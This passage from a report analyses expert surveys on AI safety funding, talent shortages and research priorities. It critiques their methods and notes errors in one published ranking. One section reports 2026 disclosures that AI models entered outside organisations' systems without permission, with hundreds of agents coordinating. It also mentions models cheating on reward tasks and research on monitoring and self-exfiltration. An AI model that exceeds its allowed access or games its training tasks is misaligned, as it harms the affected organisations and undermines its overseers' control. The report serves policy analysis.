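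Verifiable architectures and access control both have promise scores that round to 13.06, but for different reasons. All four people who rated access control thought it important, though on average they doubted that the money would achieve much, so a funder might ask what a larger sum could do. Some experts were enthusiastic about verifiable architectures and others thought the work was hopeless, so it would make more sense there to find out why they disagree.

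The promise score also doesn't show whether the same people rated an area highly on both questions. Suppose one respondent gives an area 5 for both importance and tractability, and another gives it 1 for both. Both averages are 3, so the promise score is 9. The score is also 9 if one respondent gives 5 for importance and 1 for tractability and the other does the reverse, although neither of them thinks the area is both important and tractable.

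On the IAPS website, O'Brien and colleagues tell funders that there is "strong expert consensus" on tests of dangerous capabilities, scalable oversight and work on multiple agents. The variances in the ratings partly support this, as respondents agreed most about hidden capabilities, followed by multi-agent security, the validation of interpretability methods, evaluation methodology and the oversight of AI agents. But of these areas, only the oversight of AI agents is also among the five with the highest promise scores. The other four areas with the highest promise scores had three or four ratings each, which is too few to establish a consensus even if the answers were similar.

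Respondents disagreed most about verifiable architectures, followed by feature and circuit analysis (the attempt to identify which parts of a model are responsible for particular behaviour) and data-centre security. Four of the ten most disputed areas concern the security of hardware and infrastructure.

Interpretability appears on both lists. Seven or eight people agreed that researchers should check whether interpretability methods work, and that area ranked 13th. About as many people, probably mostly the same ones, were split over feature and circuit analysis, which ranked 60th. They may have been split because some of them want better evidence that the tools work before anyone spends much more on using them, but the published results don't include enough comments to confirm this.

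Comparisons between categories are also uncertain because respondents chose which categories to rate, and some groups may have been stricter than others. For example, ten people rated debate, a method in which AI models argue with each other and a human judges who has the better case, and it ranked 32nd. If those ten were half a point stricter on each question than the other respondents, correcting for this would raise debate to 7th. There is no sign that they were stricter, but there is no way to check because the survey had no set of areas that everyone rated.

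Judging by the newborn health data, such differences can be large. Experts in high-income countries gave a median score of 57 out of 100, while those in poorer countries gave 72. Yoshida and colleagues also found that only 8 ideas appeared in the top 20 of both groups. Both groups scored the same list, so a generous group raised the scores of all the ideas, whereas a generous group in the 2025 survey would have raised only the scores of the areas in its own categories.

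*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* mentions this problem of hidden subgroups among the usual criticisms of expert rankings, along with incomplete lists and the suspicion that other experts would produce a different order. A survey could show how strict each group was simply by asking every respondent to rate the same three or four familiar areas. Until then, comparisons within a category are more reliable than comparisons between categories.

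### Errors in the published top 15

O'Brien and colleagues say their list of the 15 most promising areas contains only those that averaged at least 4 on both questions. In the full results in the appendix, two of the 15 don't meet this condition, and two areas that do are missing from the list.

| Overall rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | On the published list? | Meets the stated condition? |
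|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Safety and emergent behaviour when agents interact | 4.57 | 3.86 | Yes | No |
| 12 | How language models reason, and the limits of their reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | Yes | No |
| 16 | Transparency and communication between agents | 4.00 | 4.25 | No | Yes |
| 19 | Aligning AI with several value systems at once | 4.00 | 4.00 | No | Yes |

The authors seem to have printed the first 15 rows of the full ranking without applying the condition. They may have applied it in an earlier draft, because the text describes evaluation methodology as the 12th most promising area, which would be its rank in a correctly filtered list. It is 14th in the printed list. Because of the error, research on how models reason also appears both among the most promising areas and among those that are important but hard to advance.

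The discussion contains other slips. It gives multi-agent security a tractability score of 4.14, while the table has 4.00. It also states that only one other category, tests for specific dangers, matched multi-agent research in having all its areas in the top 30, but one area in that category had no score. The comparison omits arguably the best-supported result in the ranking, which is that all five areas in the science of AI evaluation are in the top 25, with 14 to 16 ratings each.

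These mistakes don't change the general preference for testing and monitoring. But the full table is a safer source than the list of 15, because if a funder treated the list as a cut-off, the mistakes would cause two areas to gain funding and two to lose it.

### How the ranking looks after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered outside computer systems without permission. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* covers Anthropic's disclosure, which came days after a similar one from OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta have also acknowledged incidents, and that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations its models may have affected.

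These events only partly test the ranking. Preventing self-exfiltration, which means stopping a model from copying itself to outside systems or leaking its own data, came 58th of 76, and access control came 44th. But the survey defined both areas mainly as protecting a model's weights, whereas the incidents involved models getting into other people's systems.

Some areas that fit the incidents better ranked much higher. Monitoring AI agents came 4th, multi-agent security 8th and methods for controlling untrusted models 15th. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes better monitoring as part of the response to the incidents, including new systems that watch models during tests and can stop them in real time. The high rank of multi-agent research looks reasonable in hindsight, since hundreds of agents coordinated with one another in the largest OpenAI incident.

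Even for self-exfiltration and access control, the low ranks don't show that the experts misjudged the danger, since they rated the importance of these areas at 4.00 and 4.75 respectively. The areas ranked low because respondents doubted that $10 million over two years would bring significant progress, and an incident is not evidence against that doubt. If anything, a problem that persists at companies with huge budgets is likely to be hard to solve with a modest grant.

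From early April 2026, before the July disclosures, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By early summer, most teams had met the criteria for returning to their usual jobs. If each engineer costs $400,000 a year, which is only a guess, 150 of them cost $5 million a month, so two months of their work would use up the $10 million in the survey question. The company says this work still missed the environments in which it and its partners test models.

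The incidents also don't prove that the high importance ratings were right. The survey defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage, and nothing the companies have disclosed comes close to that. Only four people rated self-exfiltration and access control, and if one of them had given self-exfiltration two more points for tractability, it would have risen from 58th to 47th.

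The survey's list of areas is more out of date than its ratings. O'Brien and colleagues compiled the list in late 2024, and it has no area specifically about keeping tests of dangerous abilities contained, even though such tests make up three of the top five areas. It also has none about flaws in the tasks that developers use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Anthropic now thinks that tasks a model can pass by cheating are a disproportionate cause of bad behaviour, and when it reviewed its own training tasks in spring 2026, it found problems with more than 10 percent of them. The closest area in the survey is probably the auditing of training data, which ranked 38th but covered only pre-training data. Repeating the survey with the same 105 areas would therefore miss two problems that at least one leading developer now considers urgent.

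## Surveys of AI researchers in general

Most AI researchers don't work on reliability or security. Surveys of this wider group have far more respondents than the 2025 IAPS survey, and some include direct questions about what researchers lack or how much attention safety deserves. But none of the large surveys covers what safety research itself lacks.

### What limited AI researchers in 2022

In June 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States about computing power, data and people. It published the results as *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023). Supporters of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource were proposing to spend $2.25 billion because they believed access to computing power mattered most, and CSET wanted to know whether researchers agreed.

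*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analysed 410 complete and 123 partial responses to a CSET survey. CSET's list of possible respondents contained 27,172 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences while at a US institution, and 3,894 who worked on AI in industry. If CSET wrote to all of them, fewer than 2 percent replied, compared with about 10 percent for the IAPS survey. Two thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities and 29 percent at companies.

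| Question | People | Data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the success of the respondent's most significant project | 90% | 51% | 52% |
| First thing to spend on if the project's budget doubled | 52% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 47% | 59% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 44% | 40% |

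CSET concludes that a lack of talent holds most researchers back more than a lack of computing power does. The first row is weak evidence for this because it reflects the average value of talent rather than its marginal value. Nearly all researchers would say that skill matters to a project's success, but a project can depend heavily on skills its team already has.

The budget question is better because it asks what respondents would do with additional money. CSET counted "hiring researchers" and "hiring more programmers or engineers" together as talent, but that doesn't explain the result, since at least one of the two must have drawn 26 percent or more. However, a researcher who would spend extra money on hiring presumably expects to find someone to hire, so the answer looks more like a sign of a funding constraint than a talent constraint.

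When CSET asked which government resources would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 computing power, 238 data and 148 technical staff. Many researchers seem to want more staff but prefer to get grants and choose the staff themselves.

The last two rows of the table show how much the answers depend on whether respondents are thinking about their own project or the whole field. People came first by a wide margin for individual projects and last as an explanation of the field's past progress. The wording also changed, from "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" to the number of researchers, and respondents could consistently consider a good colleague invaluable without thinking the same of a larger field. For the next decade, respondents put better algorithms first, with 53 percent in strong agreement. Algorithms come from ideas, which none of the table's three columns measures.

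CSET's best evidence comes from asking respondents how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned a project because they lacked computing power, data or available researchers. They had rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing power, and 43 percent had never rejected one for lack of computing power. However, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they lacked computing power.

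These answers probably understate the effect of limited computing power, because people adapt to what they have. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this consistently never considers a project that needs more computing power, so they never have to reject one. Surveys of safety researchers could have a similar problem if respondents have learned not to plan experiments on models they can't access.

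### Universities and companies

CSET found that academics and researchers in industry differed less than the debate about computing power suggests. Academics had spent less on computing for their most demanding project, but they reported using about as many GPU-hours as people in industry. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the kind of chip that trains and runs most AI models.) Academics were more likely to say that their need for computing power had grown faster than their access to it over the previous two years. But they were not significantly more worried that a lack of computing power would limit their future contributions, and most did not see it as a major reason to leave for industry.

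Gelles and colleagues mention that the similarity in GPU-hours may be misleading, because an hour on a cheap chip counts the same as an hour on an expensive one. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists speeds for chips common in universities. The A100, which cost $19,000, does over four times as many calculations per second as the RTX 3090, which cost $1,300. Two researchers who report the same number of hours may therefore have done very different amounts of computing.

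The heaviest users of computing power worried most about not having enough, and academics among them worried more than any other group. This is relevant to safety research because some of it involves the largest models. An average across AI fields such as robotics and computer vision can hide a severe shortage in one area, and Gelles and colleagues say this is the case for "foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

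The survey is also old. CSET carried it out about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer researchers needed to work with large language models. It describes the constraints on AI research in 2022 reasonably well, but it is weak evidence for deciding what to fund now.

### Computing power and access to models

Khandelwal and colleagues ran a more recent but much smaller survey of university hardware. In April 2024 they surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions, whom they found through Twitter, word of mouth and university Slack channels. About 60 percent were PhD students. People frustrated with their hardware are probably more inclined to answer a survey about it, so the results may be too negative.

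The typical respondent could use between one and eight GPUs for days at a time, and better-equipped respondents could use them for weeks. About 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's hardware at or below the midpoint, 3 out of 5. This is consistent with CSET's finding that people and data were scarcer than computing power, because the 2024 survey asked only about computing power.

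Khandelwal and colleagues also measured what academics could do with this hardware. Their main example is Pythia-1B, a small language model that its developers trained on 64 GPUs in three days, or 192 GPU-days. A university group with four A100s would need 41 days to train the same model with default settings, but only 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best combination of known techniques for saving time and memory. The improvement came entirely from using the same chips better, so a lack of engineering skill explains part of the shortage of computing power that researchers experience.

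Skill can only partly make up for a lack of computing power. Even with the best settings, a version of the model about seven times larger would take 170 days on the same four chips, and the models that companies sell are far larger than that. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000, so in this range a lack of computing power is mainly a funding constraint that a grant can remove.

Many safety projects, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or studying how it works internally, involve running or adjusting an existing model rather than training one from scratch. Most of the academics surveyed in 2024 already used their GPUs for work of this kind, with 70 to 80 percent using them for tasks such as running models, adjusting them or training small ones, and 57 percent for analysing them. Only 17 percent trained language or other models from scratch on a larger scale, and those models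 had fewer than a billion parameters. The shortage of computing power that academics complain about may therefore be less serious for much of safety research. It would still matter for studies of how bad behaviour develops during training, or for work with the larger open models. In 41 percent of cases, the institution's cluster couldn't combine several machines, and one respondent complained that this made it hard to fit models of more than 7 billion parameters.

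Access to models is a separate constraint. An outside researcher can usually send questions to a company's most advanced model, but can't inspect its internal workings or retrain it unless the company agrees. Suppose a university has the researchers and money to study whether a company's newest model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If the method requires the model's internal calculations, more researchers or money won't help until the company provides access. Access is then the bottleneck for that project, even if the same group would report a lack of money for its other projects.

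It is hard to say how common such cases are, because neither CSET nor Khandelwal and colleagues measured how often researchers abandon a project because they can't get a model. IAPS based its recommendation for cheaper and earlier access to advanced models on little more than one comment. In CSET's survey, some respondents asked the government for open versions of particular tools, including GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, which shows that the problem existed in 2022.

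### Whether society should prioritise safety research more

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Most of its questions are about when AI will gain various abilities and how dangerous it might be, but one is about how much society should "prioritize AI safety research, relative to how much it is currently prioritized".

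According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 70 percent of the 1,329 people who answered this question chose "more" or "much more", up from 47 percent in 2016. The 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues instead of two, but this probably doesn't explain the rise, because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports similar opinions among respondents from the old and new venues.

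Most of the increase seems to have come years before ChatGPT and the public argument about AI risk that followed. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a figure of 68 percent from a separate survey in 2019. The comparison with 2016 is only rough, because the 2019 survey described safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, and few engineers would probably object to that.

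AI Impacts also defines the field broadly, as any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capabilities. Its examples are interpretability, formal verification, long-term existential risks, bias in AI models, and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Someone who wants more work on biased hiring software and someone who wants more work on models that deceive their developers would both answer "more". The result is therefore a good measure of general support for the field but shows little about which parts of it researchers value.

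The answers are also relative to how much effort respondents believe is already being made. Philanthropic spending on safety has grown a great deal, so a researcher who said "more" in 2016 and again in 2023 may have been asking for a much larger field the second time. But a respondent who hadn't noticed the growth might have been asking for a level the field had already reached.

Most importantly, respondents did not have to say what society should give up in exchange. Another question in the 2023 survey suggests how much this matters. AI Impacts presented the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable system could do great harm if its goals differed slightly from its designers' goals. It then asked how valuable it is to work on this problem today, compared to other problems in AI.

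| Answer in 2023 | Priority society should give safety research, compared with now | Value of working on Russell's problem, compared with other AI problems |
|---|---|---|
| Much more | 34% | 9% |
| More | 36% | 22% |
| About the same | 22% | 39% |
| Less | 6% | 22% |
| Much less | 2% | 8% |

When respondents had to compare the problem with others in AI, support fell from 70 percent to 31 percent, and almost as many people thought the work less valuable as thought it more valuable. Part of the gap must come from the difference in subject, since Russell's problem is much narrower than AI Impacts' definition of safety research. But many respondents probably want more safety research without wanting money or people moved to it from other work.

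More than half of respondents (54 percent) called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. Some of those who considered it important but not especially valuable to work on may have doubted that anyone could make progress yet. If so, the obstacle for them is more a lack of good ideas than a lack of funding, although respondents weren't asked to explain their answers.

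AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Czech technology site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that about a tenth of those invited took part. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future, and the mean was 18 percent. In 2023 the median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, so researchers may have become somewhat more worried, or their views may have barely changed. These answers don't show whether respondents think more research would reduce the danger.

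### The survey of more than 4,000 researchers

The largest of these surveys is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), from University College London (UCL). The researchers emailed nearly 100,000 authors of recent AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The survey covered attitudes to risks, benefits and responsibility, and contained little about what researchers need for their own work.

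Only 3.4 percent of answers to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" mentioned existential risk. The paper presents this result as a corrective to the attention that long-term dangers receive in discussions of AI safety. It also argues that AI Impacts hides the variety of researchers' concerns by asking them for probabilities of extinction.

The share of researchers whose main worry falls within reliability and security research could be anywhere from 3 percent to more than a quarter, depending on how broadly the field is defined. The low end counts only the 3.4 percent of answers about existential risk, a figure that is easy to misuse as a measure of support for safety research. Adding alignment and control (4.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent), the opacity of AI systems (3.8 percent), errors and unreliability (4.0 percent), and security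 (1.2 percent) brings the total to 18 percent of answers. The share of people is slightly lower, since one answer could count in up to three categories. Malicious use, the most common worry, would add up to 10.6 percent more, and some reliability and security research tries to prevent it.

A question that lets respondents choose only one worry doesn't measure how many of them take a given danger seriously. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which asked about a list of scenarios, 73 percent expressed substantial or extreme concern that AI could help dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The UCL survey also included lists, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77 percent of its respondents selected misinformation as a possible harm and 59 percent selected cybercrime. Neither the low percentages from single-choice questions nor the high ones from lists measure how much safety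 research respondents want.

Two of the UCL questions are closer to research policy. One asked how government funding should change for various areas of AI. Respondents clearly favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI. But these are areas where people use AI, so a preference for healthcare could mean more money for new diagnostic tools, for checking that they are safe, or for both.

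The other asked whether the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research, and a majority agreed. This complaint is about the direction of research, but it differs from prioritisation uncertainty. People who object to industry's influence may have a clear idea of what researchers should study and think the wrong people are deciding. Better evidence about which research is most useful wouldn't satisfy them unless it also changed who controls the funding.

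O'Donovan and colleagues also found that most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source. Open models would give outside researchers access they now lack, but would also give it to people who want to misuse the models. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define "open source" or ask respondents for their reasons, so it is unclear how many had research in mind. Only 0.6 percent of answers to the question about worries concerned high costs, including the complaint that only rich organisations can afford the necessary GPUs. This low share is to be expected because the question was about the dangers of AI, and it doesn't suggest that researchers find computing power cheap.

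### Why these answers don't identify the bottleneck

Researchers who tell AI Impacts that society should give safety research much more priority may have different bottlenecks in mind. One might have a good project and no grant. Another might run a laboratory with money to spare but be unable to find anyone to lead a new team. A third might think that companies should move some of their existing engineers to safety work, and a fourth might believe that most current safety research is useless and want people to try something different. A large new grant programme would be sure to help only the first. Even if everyone in the field gave this answer, a funder would learn that researchers want more safety research, but not how to bring it about.

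The CSET survey has the opposite limitation. It covers what holds researchers back, but in AI research generally, where the shortages may differ from those in safety research. For example, CSET's respondents often gave up projects for lack of data, whereas a team that studies how a language model behaves can usually produce its own by running the model. Supervisors, by contrast, could be scarcer in safety research. A university with plenty of professors who can supervise a thesis on computer vision may have none who can supervise one on AI control, and a larger supply of AI researchers in general would take years to change that.

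Some shortages probably affect both safety research and other AI research. If large companies outbid everyone else for experienced engineers, a robotics laboratory and a safety non-profit will both struggle to hire. The effect may still differ, because some people will accept a lower salary to work on a problem they consider urgent, and the non-profit may have a donor whose money is reserved for safety.

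CSET's survey would have too few safety researchers among its respondents to analyze their answers separately. If one in fifty of the 410 complete responses came from someone in the field, that would be about eight people. Only CSET could try, because the project's online archive, *Compute Survey 2022*, contains the questionnaire and the analysis code but not the individual answers.

Prolific, a company that supplies human feedback to AI developers, directly asked AI practitioners to name their biggest bottleneck in advancing safety and alignment work. The most common answer was limits on the quality, consistency or scale of human feedback (30 percent), followed by difficulties with evaluation (24 percent), gaps in the theory of how models work (22 percent), and a lack of computing power and other resources (15 percent).

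Prolific sells what came first in its survey, so the result needs confirmation from someone who doesn't. The answers still differ greatly from the usual three bottlenecks of money, skilled people and uncertainty about direction. Most are technical problems, as expected from people thinking about the work itself rather than how to staff or pay for it. But they also overlap with the usual three. For example, a team could improve its human feedback by paying for more, hiring someone who knows how to collect it well, or finding a method that needs less. A practitioner who names feedback as the bottleneck hasn't said which of these would help most.

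## Surveys of AI safety leaders, 2017 to 2026

Since 2017, effective altruism organisations have regularly surveyed leaders of their own movement, and later leaders in AI safety, about what they are short of. The questions about money and people are more direct than those in the surveys described so far, and some were designed to price one in terms of the other. But each survey had only 19 to 59 respondents, and several covered the whole movement, in which AI is one of many causes.

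### Ratings of talent and funding, 2017 to 2019

80,000 Hours ran the 2017 and 2018 surveys mostly at the EA Leaders Forum, a yearly meeting organised by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The surveys received 38 responses in 2017 and 37 in 2018. Respondents rated from 0 to 4 how much talent and funding constrained their organisations. According to 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), talent averaged 2.6 in 2017 and 2.8 in 2018, while funding averaged 1.1 and 1.5. The ranking of talent above funding is probably reliable because the same people rated both on the same scale, though it is unclear what a score of 2.8 means.

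Most of the people invited replied (86 percent in 2017 and about two thirds in 2018), so nonresponse is less of a worry than in the IAPS survey. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem. 80,000 Hours tried to include every organisation with full-time staff that committed effective altruists had founded. This excluded groups that had failed to raise enough money for a salary, so the sample leaned towards organisations that had already solved their funding problem. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) mentions that donations were only just enough for the large charities that already supported the movement, and that there might be little money ready for new ones.

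The 2017 survey also included a question close to the definition of a bottleneck. Eighteen respondents estimated how much more good their organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, and how much more if its quality-adjusted pool of applicants doubled. The average answers were 36 percent for funding and 48 percent for applicants. When 80,000 Hours gave larger organisations more weight, the averages were 28 and 49 percent.

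These answers suggest that the organisations were short of both money and good applicants. The leaders expected doubling the budget to achieve quite a lot, whereas it would have achieved nothing in the earlier example with a $20 million budget and 40 supervisors. The answers also can't show which of the two a donor should fund, because nobody knows what it costs to double the number of good applicants. If it costs three times as much as doubling the budget, adding to the budget is the better purchase despite its smaller effect.

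Many organisations reported in 2018 that neither talent nor funding was a severe constraint. 80,000 Hours suggested that they might instead lack management capacity or insights, or might already be the right size. The third survey, which CEA and 80,000 Hours ran in mid-2019, supports the suggestion that management was a constraint. Its 33 respondents could name constraints other than talent and funding, and they mentioned management and the capacity to train new staff by far the most often. One wrote that better supervision would allow the organisation to hire more researchers. The ratings for talent and funding had barely changed since 2018.

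The 2019 scale defines "talent constrained" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. Respondents were supposed to choose the lowest rating if they could hire many outstanding candidates given the money or the capacity to absorb them. An organisation with excellent applicants but nobody to manage them would therefore count as unconstrained by talent, although a lack of people who can lead is usually considered a talent shortage too.

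### How much of this concerned AI

Only five of the 37 respondents in 2018 worked at organisations devoted to AI: AI Impacts, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety non-profit. In 2017, four of 38 did. Others worked at organisations that covered AI among other subjects, such as Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The average ratings also include respondents from animal charities and from organisations that recruit people into the movement, so they can't show whether AI safety had a greater shortage of people or of money.

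In 2018, respondents could choose up to six types of talent that their own organisation would need over the next five years, and up to six that the whole movement would need. Nineteen chose machine learning and technical AI expertise for the movement, but only 11 chose it for their own organisation. The gap was wider for government and policy experts, whom 23 chose for the movement and 7 for their own organisation. Respondents mostly wanted managers, generalist researchers and people to run operations, such as budgets, offices and hiring, for their own organisations.

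Respondents may therefore have been reporting a general impression that AI safety needed engineers, formed from conversations with colleagues rather than from trying to hire any. Demand for operations staff fell sharply in 2019, which suggests that such lists go out of date within about a year. One respondent in 2019 complained that AI already got a disproportionate share of the movement's attention, and that this led to overfunding and frustrated many people who could not find a way to contribute.

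In the 2018 survey, 80,000 Hours also asked how much Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay to add a person to the community who could get a certain kind of job. Eighteen people answered.

| Kind of job the person could get | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI | $2.5 million | $3.3 million |
| AI-related job as a senior security official in the US government | $2.5 million | $11.8 million |
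| AI strategy research | $1.4 million | $4.0 million |
| Policy research on catastrophic biological risks | $950,000 | $1.6 million |

The medians for technical AI safety research and the government job are more than twice the median for biological risks. This is the clearest sign in these early surveys that leaders considered people in AI safety especially scarce. But the question is about a person who is already good enough for the job. To find one, a funder has to pay for training and recruitment, and most of the people these produce don't end up in such jobs. The survey doesn't estimate how many people a funder would have to train or recruit to get one who does.

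80,000 Hours also points out that respondents may have made different assumptions about where the money would come from. Some may have thought of this year's grants for AI and similar causes, and others of the last dollars Open Philanthropy spends, which might otherwise go to global health in thirty years. Someone who had those last dollars in mind, and considered them much less valuable than this year's grants, would give a far higher figure for the same researcher.

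### What leaders would give up to keep a recent hire

The most widely discussed question in these surveys was about people the organisations had already hired. In 2018, 80,000 Hours asked leaders to imagine that a typical recent hire had to stop working for three years, for them or for anyone else, and to say how much money they would need to receive today to be indifferent to the loss. In the slightly different 2017 question, the hire had instead become available three years later.

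The median answer for a senior hire rose from $1 million in 2017 to $3 million in 2018, and the median for a junior hire rose from $250,000 to $450,000. Nine of the 27 people who answered the senior question in 2018 named at least $10 million. The 2018 senior median was ten times what an organisation would pay a senior employee over the three years at a salary of $100,000 a year.

80,000 Hours considered the answers in the two years very similar, but the median for senior hires tripled while the average fell slightly. In 2018, a tenth of the answers for senior hires were $380,000 or less and another tenth were $20 million or more. When answers vary this much among fewer than thirty people, a few changes of mind can change the median a lot.

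If hires were worth this much, it is hard to explain why the organisations weren't hiring faster, or why they turned away applicants who looked qualified. Some leaders had explained in 2017 why they didn't simply raise salaries. One guessed that paying 50 percent more would increase hiring by about 10 percent and total costs by about 30 percent, because existing staff would need raises too. Another thought qualified people "just don't really exist". A third thought plenty of people could eventually do the work, but that it was difficult to train them and learn to trust them.

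The 2018 survey also compared the urgency of hires and donations. The median respondent considered one good hire now as valuable as two equally able people who arrived two years later, which implies a discount rate of 41 percent a year. The median rate for donations was 16 percent. This gap may overstate how much more urgently people were needed than money, because a few respondents said they placed little value on the second person, having no need for two people with the same skills. That would raise the implied rate even if hiring were not urgent.

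### Why the sums were so large

After readers challenged the figures, 80,000 Hours published *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* in May 2019. It considered several explanations and thought that mistakes had probably pushed up the estimates. Most respondents seem to have spent only a couple of minutes on the question. Losing a colleague is much easier to picture than how the organisation would adapt or what it could do with a few million dollars. Respondents may also have forgotten that a departure would free some of a manager's time. Other factors may have lowered the estimates, since a high figure might discourage donors and leaders may have overlooked that junior staff can grow into managers.

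Differences between candidates could have led even a careful respondent to give a high figure. In an example from 80,000 Hours, every hire takes up management time worth $100,000 a year. A candidate who produces $150,000 of value adds a net $50,000, while one who produces $110,000 adds only $10,000. The first candidate produces 36 percent more but adds five times as much net value. A third candidate who produces $100,000 adds nothing, though this person might look well qualified. This would explain how an organisation can value its recent hires highly and still reject most applicants.

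Some organisations may also have found it easy to raise money. Another $3 million is worth little to an organisation that can already fund everything it wants to do, so a high figure may reflect how little it values extra money rather than how much it values staff. 80,000 Hours considers such answers poor evidence for people choosing between a job and earning money to donate, because they could donate to a needier organisation instead. The answers are still useful evidence that the organisation itself isn't short of money, but they can't be extended to the rest of the field.

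Finally, keeping someone spares the organisation a new search, which according to 80,000 Hours can take more than a year, including selection and training. If avoiding that search accounts for much of the value of keeping them, the bottleneck is vetting candidates, and a campaign to attract more applicants would add to that work.

80,000 Hours concluded that leaders place a very high value on recent hires, but that nobody should base career decisions on the amounts. It also drafted a better question, in which a genie offers the organisation either a new applicant or a sum of money. The applicant would be as far ahead of the next best applicant as the organisation's last hire had seemed to be, and the money could be shared among any organisations or people it likes. This would compare a new person with a realistic alternative and let respondents send the money wherever it was most useful.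 80,000 Hours had not tested the question when it published the draft.

### Nineteen AI safety experts in 2023

The first survey in this series to focus on AI safety was conducted in 2023, ahead of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who help run the effective altruism movement. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), sent questions to 54 experts at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and MIRI. Nineteen (35 percent) replied. Eight worked only on technical safety or its funding and support, eight only on governance, and three on both. The organisers advise readers to treat the results as the views of experts "who are well-known to experienced CEA employees".

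Respondents most wanted information security experts, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising machine learning PhD students. Technical and governance specialists largely agreed. Both ranked information security experts highest, although technical specialists rated PhD students equally highly and governance specialists ranked current policymakers second.

Justen and colleagues asked whether respondents would like to see more or less outreach to each group on the margin, taking into account how hard the group is to reach. They present the answers as a list of the talent that AI safety lacks, but a respondent could want more outreach to security experts because the field has too few of them, because hardly anyone was trying to recruit them, or because they seemed easy to persuade. The result also doesn't show that organisations had vacancies for security experts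 or the money to pay them. It is still consistent with a shortage of engineers who know both computer security and machine learning, which could explain why some security areas scored low on tractability in the IAPS survey.

The experts gave more varied answers when the organisers asked what was going badly. Some pointed to a shortage of people with impressive general or technical records who also understood the risks well. Others criticised the direction of research, citing a lot of unhelpful work, slow progress on evaluations, a lack of workable plans, and the lack of any framework for assessing plans to align AI. The last complaint amounts to severe uncertainty about what to prioritise.

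The list also includes "too much funding", even though the crypto exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors, had collapsed less than a year earlier. The summary doesn't explain the complaint or give the number of respondents who made it. The question was open-ended, and the organisers describe the output as a brainstorm because respondents didn't rate each other's answers. The list therefore doesn't show that experts in 2023 generally considered the field overfunded.

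But the same survey shows other signs of doubt about extra money. Respondents had to assume that 30 percent of the movement's money and talent went to AI safety, and then say what the share should be over the next one or two years. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 100 percent. One wanted at least half of the best movement builders to concentrate on AI safety. Another suggested 25 percent because "I'm not very excited about our current marginal use of resources", but added that the right answer might be above 30 percent if better uses existed. A few others doubted that additional spending was effective compared with the alternatives. These respondents seem to have seen a shortage of good projects, which more people might solve if they brought good ideas.

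The organisers also opened a similar survey to the public, and 36 members of the movement answered it. Michel's summary says some of them complained that nobody oversees how people enter AI safety and governance, or looks for gaps. Others worried about the movement's reliance on Open Philanthropy. The respondents were volunteers rather than AI safety experts, so their answers at most weakly suggest that surveys should ask about poor coordination separately.

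### The 2024 forum and AE Studio's survey

The 2024 Meta Coordination Forum again covered the whole effective altruism movement. Rethink Priorities, together with CEA and 80,000 Hours, surveyed 25 attendees, whom CEA had chosen with a particular focus on funding and the movement's public image. On average, they thought that 26.8 percent of the movement's resources should go to AI. The results are therefore mainly about organisations that support the movement, and only indirectly about AI safety research.

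For the question about funding, respondents imagined a large new donor who would support their organisation for a year, up to the point where extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as it was at the time of the survey. The median organisation could use another $5 million. Together, the 11 organisations could use $86.25 million, an average of $7.8 million each.

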